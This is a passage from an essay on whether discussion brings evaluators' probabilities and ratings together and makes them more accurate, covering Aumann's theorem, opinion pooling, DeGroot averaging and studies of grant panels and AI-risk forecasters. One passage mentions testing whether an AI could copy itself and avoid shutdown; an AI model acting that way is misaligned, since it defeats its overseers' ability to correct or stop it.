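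Aumann also uses a coin example to show how people can infer each other's evidence from their probabilities alone. Two people start out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, they should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. When they hear each other's estimates, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

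This is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads and a tail also give 2/3, and three tails and a head give 1/3. Suppose these are the actual results, and that each person was equally likely to get one toss or four. Their probabilities then change as follows:

| Round | Saw three heads and a tail | Saw three tails and a head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
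| 3 | 50% | 50% |

In the second round, each evaluator still leans toward their own result, because the other's number may come from a single toss. But someone who had seen only a single tail would have raised their estimate to 52% after hearing 67%, so the evaluator who answered 45% must have seen four tosses. Both now know that together they saw four heads and four tails.

### What an hour of discussion can supply

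If people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, Aumann notes, those posteriors become common knowledge. Small lapses in trust or attention allow only limited disagreement. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes a result by Monderer and Samet, which Neeman later refined. Roughly, if both people are at least 95% sure of the posteriors, at least 95% sure that both are that sure, and so on, then the posteriors differ by at most 5 percentage points. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves similar limits that also cover noisy communication. But a 5-point limit is loose when successes are rare. Ana and Ben disagree tenfold but are only 0.9 points apart, so they could satisfy it without moving any closer.

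An hour may also be long enough, at least for ideal reasoners. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. 1/ε² is 100 if ε is ten percentage points, but a million if ε is a tenth of a point, the precision that matters to Ana and Ben.

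Real evaluators are far from ideal. To apply Bayes' rule to a colleague's opinion, an evaluator needs a prior view of what that colleague would say if the project were good and if it weren't. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, count over 300,000 combinations for someone with two colleagues and two yes-or-no questions, if the colleagues state probabilities in steps of 10%.

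Discussion can do less to create a shared prior than to meet the other conditions. Harsanyi argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so differences in probabilities must come from differences in information. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. This seems to count against a common prior, although they may instead suspect each other of systematic bias. He thought reconciling probabilities made sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not when the priors themselves differ.

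Suppose Ana's prior probability of success is 1% and Ben's is 0.1%. Any evidence whose strength they agree on multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor, so her odds stay about ten times his. Evidence that favours success by 10,000 to 1 would take her to 99% and him to 91%, but they are unlikely to find evidence that strong in an hour. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins which shows that people with different priors converge in their predictions if neither is dogmatic and both see the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence. A panel has to decide with far less evidence. Sempere's researchers had read many of the same things and may have had similar priors, but *PLOS ONE* reviewers from different schools of thought are less likely to have similar priors.

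### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Sempere held a discussion round in his second experiment of 2022, and the estimates clustered afterwards. He took this as a weak but positive sign that the estimates were accurate. He reasoned that, by Aumann's theorem, the participants shouldn't expect to agree to disagree, so convergence is good to the extent that it means less irrational disagreement.

The theorem shows that rational people with a common prior will agree, but agreement isn't proof of rationality. Sempere himself mentioned social pressure as another possible cause. The theorem also doesn't show that rational people who agree are right. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give a counterexample in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, adapted here to a grant panel. Lena knows which of two file formats a team's software can read, and Marek knows which of the two the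 data come in. The project will work only if the formats match, and every combination is equally likely, so Lena and Marek both put the chance of success at 50%. They agree from the start and learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, although combining what they know would tell them whether the project will work.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that such agreement can produce poor results or be hard to reach. In some problems that people could solve by communicating ten well-chosen bits, those who immediately agree on what to do achieve a value of only 1/32, out of a maximum of 1. Their agreement may also break down if they keep talking. Agreement that lasts is safer, but in some problems reaching it takes far more communication than telling each other everything.

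In more favourable cases, agreement does imply accuracy, in the sense that the group's beliefs are close to what they would be if it pooled all its information. Frongillo and colleagues prove this for information with diminishing returns, where Lena's evidence is less useful to someone who already has Marek's. The file formats are the opposite case, since each fact is useless without the other. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) proves a similar result for people whose private evidence is independent given the true answer, as separate tosses of a coin are independent given its bias. If these people agree on their beliefs, they have exchanged everything relevant. In either case, a group with misleading information can still agree on something false.

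Convergence is a sign that a group has pooled its information well only if such groups converge more often than groups that haven't. Suppose that 90% of groups that pooled their information well converge, compared with 70% of groups that pooled it poorly, and that a funder initially considers the two kinds of group equally likely. Seeing a group converge should then raise the funder's confidence that it pooled its information well from 50% to 56%, so the evidence seems weak. If social pressure makes groups that pooled their information poorly converge just as often, convergence is no evidence at all.

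### Why the average can be the wrong answer

Evaluators who should change their minds don't necessarily need to move toward each other. If two evaluators start from a 50% chance that a method works, each might raise this to 80% after reading a different, independent study whose result is four times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. Together, the studies make the odds 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so both evaluators should move to about 94% once they share what they read. If they had read the same study, its evidence would count only once and they should stay at 80%. Averaging their probabilities gives 80% in both cases, which is too low when the studies are independent.

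Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for combining two probabilities *p* and *q*:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

They support the rule with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in the dosage for a patient and asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out separately and is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has confirmed the answer. The rule raises it to 99.9%. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when the opinions are about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

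Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule only as a shortcut, and it can go badly wrong when the starting probability isn't 50%. Suppose that only 10% of projects like this one succeed, and that two evaluators start from that figure and are each led to 30% by independent evidence. Both have found evidence that the project will succeed, but the rule gives 16%, because it treats any figure below 50% as evidence against success. Multiplying the two evaluators' odds and dividing by the odds they both started from corrects the error and gives 62%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, include a fixed correcting factor in their general version of the rule, and recommend the simple version only for people who share no background information.

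The same reasoning applies to Ana and Ben. Suppose both knew that the funder acts on one report in 1,000, and Ana then learnt something that raised her estimate for this report to 1%. Ben has no information beyond that usual rate. If he trusts her, he should adopt her estimate and rate the report at 11, not at the average of 6.5.

Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on the order in which someone meets their colleagues. In an example from Easwaran et al., someone at 30% meets one colleague at 50% and another at 80%, and each time moves to the average of their own probability and the colleague's. They end at 60% if they meet the colleague at 50% first, and at 52.5% if they meet the colleague at 80% first. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order.

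### Colleagues with the same evidence

Philosophers who write about disagreement between peers usually consider a narrower case, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Easwaran and colleagues describe the main positions. Thomas Kelly argues that one can reasonably keep one's opinion (a steadfast view), while Christensen and Adam Elga argue that one should move toward the peer's (conciliatory views). A peer who reaches a different answer from the same evidence adds no new facts about the project, but the difference suggests that one of them made a mistake. The dispute is largely over whether one may conclude that the mistake was probably the peer's.

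Many philosophers take "giving a peer equal weight" to mean averaging. Easwaran and colleagues disagree, because equal weight requires only that the result stay the same if the two people swap opinions, and this is also true of multiplication. Which average is used matters less than whether the two people have the same evidence. If two reviewers are 60% and 90% confident in the same proposal, the ordinary average is 75%, and the geometric average that Dietrich and List favour for shared information is 79%. But if the reviewers started at 50% and relied on independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives 93%.

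It can be hard to tell whether two evaluators are relying on the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues mention people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex and, according to philosophical lore, can't explain how they do it. Two of them may look at the same chick and respond to different cues. Reviewers can at least compare their reasons. If one trusts a proposal because of the team's record and the other because of a pilot study, they have some separate evidence even though both read it.

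### Averaging until everyone agrees

One way to guarantee convergence is to have everyone average their ratings repeatedly. The statistician Morris DeGroot described such a model in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed and defended a similar one. Each member gives every member, including themselves, a weight that reflects how much they respect that person's judgment. The weights each member gives add up to 1. Members then replace their own ratings with the weighted average of everyone's ratings, and keep repeating this with the new ratings.

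Suppose A rates a project at 30 and B rates it at 90. A gives a weight of 0.8 to their own rating and 0.2 to B's. B gives 0.4 to A's rating and 0.6 to their own.

| Round | A's rating | B's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 42 | 66 | 24 |
| 2 | 46.8 | 56.4 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 52.6 | 3.8 |

Each round leaves 40% of the gap between the ratings, and they converge on 50. We can find this figure without running the rounds. B concedes 40% of the gap in each round and A concedes only 20%, so twice A's rating plus B's rating stays at 150. When the two ratings are equal, three times that rating must be 150. A's first rating therefore counts twice as much as B's in the result.

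*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives DeGroot's condition for consensus. After some number of rounds, at least one member's initial opinion must have affected everyone's. Two camps that give each other no weight never meet this condition. A group that meets it will converge regardless of what its opinions and weights were based on, so its convergence is not evidence that it is right.

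The result is credible only if the weights measure something relevant, such as accuracy. If A's errors have half the variance of B's and are independent of them, 50 is the best estimate. But then both evaluators should have used weights of 2/3 and 1/3 from the start and reached 50 in one step. In the example, they disagree about who is more accurate, so the best estimate is 42 by A's weights and 66 by B's. Repeated averaging settles this disagreement in favour of whoever gives the other's rating less weight. If A gave B's rating a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, they would settle at about 33, although A would know no more than before.

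In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) have each expert give more weight to opinions closer to their own, and prove that the experts still reach a consensus. This may describe how some people choose whom to trust, but someone who starts out wrong will give the most weight to others who are wrong in the same way.

Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic because it amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. The philosophers Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan reply that this follows only if one already accepts weighted averaging as the way to use other people's opinions. A weighted geometric average would also take everyone into account, but it gives about 43 instead of 50. They also ask why anyone should average twice. B's second rating, 66, is already partly based on A's 30, so if A averages again, A counts some of the same evidence twice.

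A later round can give evaluators new information, however. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, imagines that Ann sees Bob move toward Cara's opinion. If Ann knows that Bob can judge Cara's reliability, she has learnt something about Cara, which is a reason to change the weight she gives Cara rather than to apply the old weights again. Lehrer and Wagner allow different weights at each stage, first for skill at the subject, then for skill at recognising experts, then for skill at recognising people who can recognise experts. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan answer that nobody can make such judgments for many stages, and that later stages should matter less because people are worse at the judgments they require.

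### Deliberation against aggregation

Rules for combining opinions usually treat those opinions as given. Bradley argues that this assumption is unstable, because once the members of a panel see each other's ratings, they have new evidence. A rational person takes all available evidence into account, so the members should revise their ratings before anyone combines them. The revised ratings are also evidence, and may require further revision. In practice the revisions will end at some point, but the panel can't assume that the first ratings are already final.

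Evaluators who revise their opinions can also end up with a probability that no weighted average of those opinions gives. An example from Bradley can be adapted to a drug trial. One evaluator has established that the drug is safe and thinks there is a 30% chance that it works. The other has established that it works and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is safe. Each knows what the other was able to check, so once they exchange opinions, both should be certain that the drug is safe and works. But every weighted average of their original opinions puts the chance of this at 30%, because both evaluators did.

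The example is extreme because the evaluators are certain of what they saw, but the difficulty is general. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, when there are more than two possibilities, weighted averaging is the only rule that preserves unanimous opinions and makes the group's probability for each event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. People who learn from each other will violate both requirements. The drug evaluators, for example, agreed on 30% for one event and should have ended at 100%.

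Another problem is that the model weights each person separately and does not explicitly represent how their evidence is related. Bradley notes that if two scientists report that a hypothesis is probably true, their reports should count for more if they ran separate experiments than if they ran one together, even if a listener respects both of them equally in each case. The model also has no negative weights, which a listener might need for a colleague with a known bias. Bradley concludes that rational people have no general duty to reach a consensus on facts, since learning each other's opinions by Bayes' rule need not lead them to agree.

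Averaging may still be a fair way to settle on a number. Dietrich and List think linear averaging is justified procedurally, as a way to represent everyone's opinion, but not epistemically.

### Averaging values

Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan think that repeated averaging works better for disputes in which no answer is correct. Suppose A and B agree on all the facts, but A thinks 30% of a budget should go to preventing disease and B thinks 90%. The weight each person gives the other's view can then express how much they care about the other's wishes, or about reaching agreement, instead of measuring the other's accuracy. A weighted average is then what each of them wants, given what the other wants. Repeating the averaging also makes sense, because they still want to agree for as long as they disagree.

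They also defend giving more influence to the person who yields less. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and one keeps insisting on Thai food, the other learns that her friend's preference is strong and has a reason to give way. The insistent friend may just be stubborn. They accept that nobody can tell a vegan with a very strong preference from one who won't make even a slight compromise for her friends, but they hold that this doesn't affect whether the procedure is rational.

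This seems right for friends at dinner but much less so for evaluators. A's 30%, like Goran's judgment of the merger, is an opinion about what would be good for other people. Concern for B's feelings is a reason to eat Thai food but not to think that prevention matters more. A also benefits under this procedure from claiming to care more than A does. Anyone who believes that value judgments can be right or wrong will want the weights to measure competence, which brings back the problems of the factual case.

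There are better reasons to change one's values after hearing someone else's. Bradley distinguishes three ways Bob might respond to Alice's ranking of restaurants. He may adopt it because he wants her to enjoy the evening. He may know that she cares only about price, and learn from her ranking which places are cheap. Or he may trust her taste more than his own. He comes to share her judgment of quality only in the third case. Evaluators who report that a colleague "persuaded" them about values may mean any of the three.

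### Sharing a value and accepting a compromise

Two people can endorse the same number while holding different opinions. Dietrich and List distinguish two cases. In one, all the members adopt the collective opinion as their own. In the other, a compromise, members may keep their own opinions and use the collective one only when they act for the group. Bradley adds that members who compromise agree on the method rather than the opinion.

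Dana values a year of illness avoided as much as one paper, and Emil values it as much as a tenth of a paper. Suppose they compromise on half a paper. Project A, which avoids 100 years of illness and produces 10 papers, is then worth 60 papers, and project D, which avoids 10 years and produces 40 papers, is worth 45. Emil can honestly sign a recommendation that puts A first while still believing that D is about twice as good.

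If the two evaluators had come to share the value of half a paper, a funder could apply it to next year's projects without asking them again. If they only compromised, the figure covers only what they agreed to, and either may want to renegotiate when the projects change. A funder who isn't sure which happened can ask each of them privately how they would choose between two new projects if the decision were theirs alone.

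## How far discussion brings ratings together, and whether the result is better

Aumann's theorem describes ideal reasoners. To see how discussion changes real evaluators' ratings, we need their ratings from before and after it. Sempere collected both in his second study of 2022, which included a discussion round of the kind Leech had proposed.

### Nine grants and an hour of discussion

Six people rated nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla had also taken part in the first study, while Daniel Filan and an anonymous rater were new. Each spent two to three hours on the task.

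This time Sempere defined the quantity. Participants had to estimate how valuable each grant had turned out to be, relative to the other grants and compared with what would have happened without it. They were rating the grant rather than the project, so money for an excellent project that would have found another funder might be worth little. The study went as follows:

1. Participants read a briefing on the nine grants that Sempere had written.
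2. They compared pairs of grants in his web application, but typed ranges instead of single ratios. "1 to 10" meant that they were 90% sure the ratio lay between 1 and 10.
3. They filled in a tree of estimates. It compared each grant with a reference grant of the same category, and each reference grant with one year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.
4. They saw their two sets of results side by side and gave a best guess.
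5. About a month after the first estimates, they met for an hour and discussed the grants on which they disagreed.
6. They divided roughly 100 units of value among the nine grants.

The first estimates were so noisy that a participant's two ranges for the same grant, made by different methods, often did not overlap. After the discussion, different participants' ranges for the same grant mostly overlapped. For a grant to the University of Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, the narrowest of the six final ranges was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. All six included 48 to 54.

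### How much credit the discussion deserves

Overlap is a lenient test of agreement. A range of 0.1 to 1,000 will overlap with almost anyone else's, whether or not the evaluators have talked. Two of the other ranges for the Oxford grant, −16 to 54 and 41 to 124, also overlap, although the first includes the possibility that the grant did harm and the second is entirely above two-fifths of the value of the whole set.

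Sempere also made different comparisons before and after the discussion. The ranges that did not overlap beforehand came from one person using two methods, while the ranges that overlapped afterward came from different people using the same method. Showing convergence would require making the same comparison both times.

The best guesses come closer to a proper before-and-after comparison, but participants accidentally gave means in the first round and medians in the second. The two can differ greatly when a range is wide. In Sempere's notation, "0.1 to 1,000" stands for a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Its median is 10 and its mean is about 500, so a participant who held this same view in both rounds would appear to have lowered their estimate about fiftyfold.

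The change of method may also have mattered. Some participants found dividing 100 units less painful than comparing pairs, and one of them thought the later convergence came from common sense and from people moving points between grants. If the last method produced less noise than the first two, the ratings would have moved closer together even without discussion. The published figures also contain mistakes. A reader noticed that one participant's final range for another grant was 250 to 320, which does not contain their median of 35.

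The briefing included some of Sempere's opinions about the grants, and he later thought it might have anchored participants, although some said they had paid these opinions little attention. He was not very worried, since people can reasonably anchor on something accurate. One commenter replied that an organiser will naturally think his own opinions accurate. The briefing came before both rounds, so it can't explain a change between them, but it may explain part of the final agreement.

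One of the six missed the discussion and only read the notes. Nobody rated the grants twice without any discussion, so the study had no control group, and people often change their answers when asked again. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier study in which 42 people valued two states of health twice, seven weeks apart. About a third changed their answers, and some said the interview had made them think harder about their values. Sempere's participants had a month to think harder about theirs. His results show that six people can finish an hour's discussion with fairly compatible answers, but not how much the discussion contributed.

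### A panel that hardly moved

Stein and colleagues' own study had a cleaner design, because the method stayed the same and participants revised their ratings directly after each discussion. The fifteen participants, who were not health professionals and had an average age of 64, met five times over six months and rated 41 short descriptions of life with conditions such as multiple sclerosis, eczema and heart failure.

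The researchers used the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living in some state of health for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or death. The rating is the chance of full health at which the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who rates a state 0.9 would therefore accept a 10% risk of death to escape it. Full health is rated 1 and death 0, and a state that someone considers worse than death gets a negative rating.

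Members first rated each state alone. They then saw one another's ratings, discussed them for as long as they had something to say, and could change their own afterward. They changed 16 of the 441 ratings, or 3.6%. Seven of the fifteen members made all the changes, and even they changed only about 8% of their 207 ratings. Thirteen of the changes were of 0.1 or less. On average, discussion moved the group's mean for a state by 0.005.

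Prior agreement does not explain this, because the members' ratings of one state ranged from −0.88 to 0.88 before the discussion. Some members thought it was nearly as bad as a state can be, and others thought it was fairly tolerable. The range was the same after the discussion.

There are good reasons why this panel moved so little. The researchers told members that they didn't have to agree or take account of one another's views. Members also seem to have shared little new information. They mostly described their attitudes, such as how they weighed pain against loss of mobility, or how a condition would stop them from writing or skiing. Each member was rating what the state would mean for their own life. In Rabinowicz's terms these ratings are preferences, and one person's love of skiing is no evidence about how much another would miss it. The result fits Leech's view that value disagreements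 are inert over short periods. Members may also have thought changing a rating would look bad, but Stein and colleagues saw no sign of this.

Every member still found the discussions helpful, partly because they exposed mistakes. One member recalled that somebody would occasionally admit they had considered a state "from another point of view", and the others would reply that the task didn't allow it. Another thought that people took more care because they would have to justify their answers. Discussion also exposed mistakes in the focus groups in *Valuing child and adolescent health* (2021), where one participant wanted to change a rating because they "probably hadn't looked at the depression part". Discussion can correct such mistakes without changing anyone's values.

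### Eighty hours on one probability

If values are hard to change through discussion, factual disagreements should be easier to reduce that way. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by asking how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that doesn't involve values. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

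The Forecasting Research Institute's first attempt at this was a tournament in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. They worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

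One reader of the results, the blogger Scott Alexander, suggested that the participants had too little time for an unfamiliar subject among a dozen others. A follow-up in April and May 2023 met this objection by giving 22 people eight weeks for AI alone. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical member of the concerned group 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median forecasts:

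| | Sceptics | Concerned group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 points | 250 |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points | 167 |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts closed by a fifth, measured in percentage points, but the concerned group still thought a catastrophe 167 times as likely as the sceptics did. Some of the movement also had nothing to do with the discussion, though anyone who looked only at the forecasts would have attributed it to the debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that three of the six members of the concerned group who lowered their forecasts did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4.

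The researchers looked for the source of the remaining disagreement. Misunderstanding seemed unlikely, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups might instead have expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case their forecasts would soon converge as events unfolded. Participants therefore searched for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

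One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

The answer to even a good question may change a forecast only a little. For example, suppose a worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, but otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The likely result is therefore a rise of less than five points, which takes the participant further from the sceptics. The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about research on keeping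 AI under control, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

Beliefs about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The institute also asked a broader question, how likely AI was to cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So a large part of the disagreement was about timing and which harms to count.

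The groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out others, as humans did with many large mammals. These starting points act as priors, so the groups may still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as in the case of Ana and Ben.

Karger and colleagues also suspect that forecasts moved little because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the tournament participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. But stubborn people and people with different priors both move very little, so we can't tell from the lack of movement alone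 which explanation is right.

For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own members would have changed their minds by 2030. A member who changes their mind because their peers did might want to fit in, which psychologists call normative influence, or might take their peers' views as evidence, which is informational influence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely here, since when people one trusts change their minds, it suggests that they have learned something surprising.

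Estimates this far apart can still lead to the same decision. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster, since both were far too high. Researchers who run joint experiments with their opponents also report partial agreement that a single rating would not capture. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports that about 34% of such researchers said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the experiments had shown when each side's intuition holds. Joint experiments give researchers new data to discuss, however, while no experiment can show what will happen by 2100.

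Sempere's participants appeared to converge in an hour, but eight weeks of argument brought the institute's participants little closer to agreement. Part of the reason is probably that the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, while Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted.

### Consensus that stays close to the average

The European Union's Marie Curie programme asks three raters to score each proposal separately and then meet to agree on a score from 0 to 100. Pina and colleagues found a correlation of 0.957 between the average of the three separate scores and the agreed score across 24,897 proposals. The two scores differed by less than 2 points for 61% of proposals.

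Disagreement before discussion made surprisingly little difference to how well the average matched the agreed score. In the 8.3% of cases where all three raters were at least 10 points apart from one another, the correlation between the two was still 0.917. Discussion moved only 368 proposals (1.5%) by 10 points or more, about half of them up and half down. For most proposals, the raters did not need to meet in Brussels. Pina and colleagues suggest that the programme could use the average for most proposals and keep discussion for the 15% or so with large differences.

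The agreed scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so even with a correlation of 0.957, the average and the agreed score typically differ by about 3 points. That difference may decide the result for an applicant near a funding line.

The agreement between raters that Pina and colleagues describe as high may be more modest. The separate scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.67, but this seems to be for the average of three raters, because different raters' scores on the same criterion correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.4. If so, the reliability of a single rater is about 0.40, at the top of the range that Teplitskiy and colleagues found typical of peer review. The same rater's scores on different criteria correlated much more strongly, at about 0.56 to 0.74, which looks like the halo effect that Beigh and colleagues warned of.

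Discussion changed more at the National Institutes of Health. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, studied 1,395 applications that NIH panels had discussed. Scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, and the average first score from the three assigned reviewers had a correlation of 0.78 with the whole panel's final score. Discussion barely affected the overall average, because scores improved for 45% of applications and got worse for 51%.

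The effect was largest among applications with first scores between 1.46 and 1.60, close to where many reviewers assumed the funding line to be. Only 37% of these stayed in that band, while 34% improved and 29% got worse. About 13% of all applications ended with a score of 1.75 or better after moving by at least 0.15, enough to affect the funding decision.

In a fifth of cases, the final score was outside the range of the three reviewers' first scores, so it could not have been a weighted average of them. Panel members may have learnt something from the discussion that none of the three had known. But everyone else on the panel of 20 to 35 people also voted, so the final score might have fallen outside the range even if the three had never changed their minds. The agreed Marie Curie score came from the same three people who had given the first scores, which may be why it stayed so close to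 their average. Martin and colleagues show that discussion affects who gets money, but they had no measure of whether it helps panels choose better research.

### Four panels and the same applications

To check whether his participants had converged on something like the truth, Sempere suggested having a separate group rate the same grants and comparing the results. If discussion helps people see what a project is worth, two groups that discuss it separately should end up closer to each other than they began.

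Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, in *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), ran this test on grant applications. They divided 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels, which drew on a shared pool of 25 applications. Three of a panel's reviewers scored each of its applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed only the half with the best initial scores, as real NIH panels do. After each discussion, that application's three reviewers announced their final scores, and the rest of the panel scored it too.

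The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance.

| | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| First scores, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| First scores, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
| Final scores, three assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Final scores, whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion raised agreement within panels from almost none to a good deal. Contrary to what Pier and colleagues had expected, agreement between panels seems to have fallen, from 0.231 to −0.052, so knowing one panel's final scores would not have helped to predict another's.

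The first row includes weak applications that the panels never discussed, which makes the fall look larger than it is. Without them, agreement between panels was close to zero both before and after the meetings. The safer conclusion is that discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels.

A second test does suggest that the panels moved apart. Twelve applications were each discussed by two or more panels. For these, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel, based on the three reviewers' mean scores, grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

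The differences between panels' scores grew by a factor of 1.8 after discussion, which is roughly what we would expect if each panel converged on one member's opinion. When three reviewers make independent errors, the variance of their average is a third of the variance of a single score. Replacing each panel's average with one member's score would therefore increase the differences between panels by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If the reviewers had moved to their average instead, as the Marie Curie raters nearly did, the differences would not have changed.

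However, the way panels chose applications for discussion could produce some of the same effect. A panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers' first scores were good, so the first scores from different panels had to be fairly similar. The final scores had no such restriction. Twelve applications are too few to separate the two explanations. The reviewers also knew that no money depended on their decisions, although most rated the meetings as very similar to real ones.

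A Finnish study with more applications had a similar result. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels. Both panels assessed the same 65 applications for medical research, and discussion did not improve reliability. Pina and colleagues summarise this and one other study as showing that discussion reduces disagreement among individual raters without making the final score more reliable. So agreement at the end of a meeting doesn't show that another group would agree too.

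### Talking about what a score means

Pier and colleagues filmed their four meetings and found 71 moments when reviewers discussed how to use the scale, which the paper calls score calibration talk. In 56 of these, a reviewer explained their own score. In the other 15, someone challenged another person's score, for example by saying "Your comments are meaner than your score."

In another case, a reviewer called an application average but gave it a 4. A colleague said it sounded more like a 5. The reviewer listed some strengths and said he would improve the score to a 2 if the applicants fixed the main weakness. The colleague asked whether he was using the 4 to encourage them, and he agreed. The two had no evident disagreement about the application, but the reviewer was using the number to send the applicants a message, while his colleague was treating it as a measurement.

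The most striking challenge came from the chair of a panel. Three reviewers had given an application an average score of 3.0 (lower is better) before the meeting, and each had then announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that "these are pretty serious concerns" and that 4 was a very good score for a proposal with such problems. One reviewer immediately changed to 5 and the other two followed, though none of them had learnt anything new about the application since announcing a 4. The panel's final score was 50 on NIH's scale for whole panels, which runs from 10 (best) to 90. Another panel gave the same application 30.

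Panels with more challenges also had more score changes (correlation 0.98), but four panels are far too few to rely on this figure, and Pier and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. Reviewers' explanations of their own scores were almost unrelated to the number of changes.

The chair may well have been right. If the reviewers' concerns were serious and they had been using the scale too generously, the correction made their scores better reflect what they already thought. But each panel works out its own standard. NIH also ranks an application against others that the same panel has reviewed, which can correct for a panel that is harsher on everything, but not for one that is harsher on some applications and kinder to others.

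Correcting for a panel's general harshness cannot remove disagreement about a particular application, as the one that Pier and colleagues call "Abel" shows. One panel gave it a final score of 20, another 29.1 and a third 50, while the fourth did not rate it highly enough to discuss. The panel that gave it 20 was the harshest of the four on average, and the panel that gave it 50 was the most lenient, so measuring each score from its panel's average would widen the gap between the two from 30 points to about 37.

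### What convergence does to accuracy

Suppose three evaluators rate a project at 2, 3 and 7, and the correct rating is 6. Their average is 4. For any set of ratings x_i with average *m*, and any correct answer *T*, this identity holds:

average of (x_i − T)² = (m − T)² + average of (x_i − m)²

The left side is how wrong the evaluators are individually, on average. The first term on the right is how wrong their average rating is, and the second is how much they disagree. In the example, 8.67 = 4 + 4.67.

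If a discussion brings all three evaluators to 4, the last term disappears and the typical evaluator becomes more accurate. But a funder who would have used the average anyway gains nothing, because the average was already 4. If they all settle on 7 instead, the squared error of the group's rating falls from 4 to 1, and if they all settle on 2, it rises to 16. The evaluators converge completely in all three cases, but whether the funder gets a more accurate rating depends on which evaluators moved.

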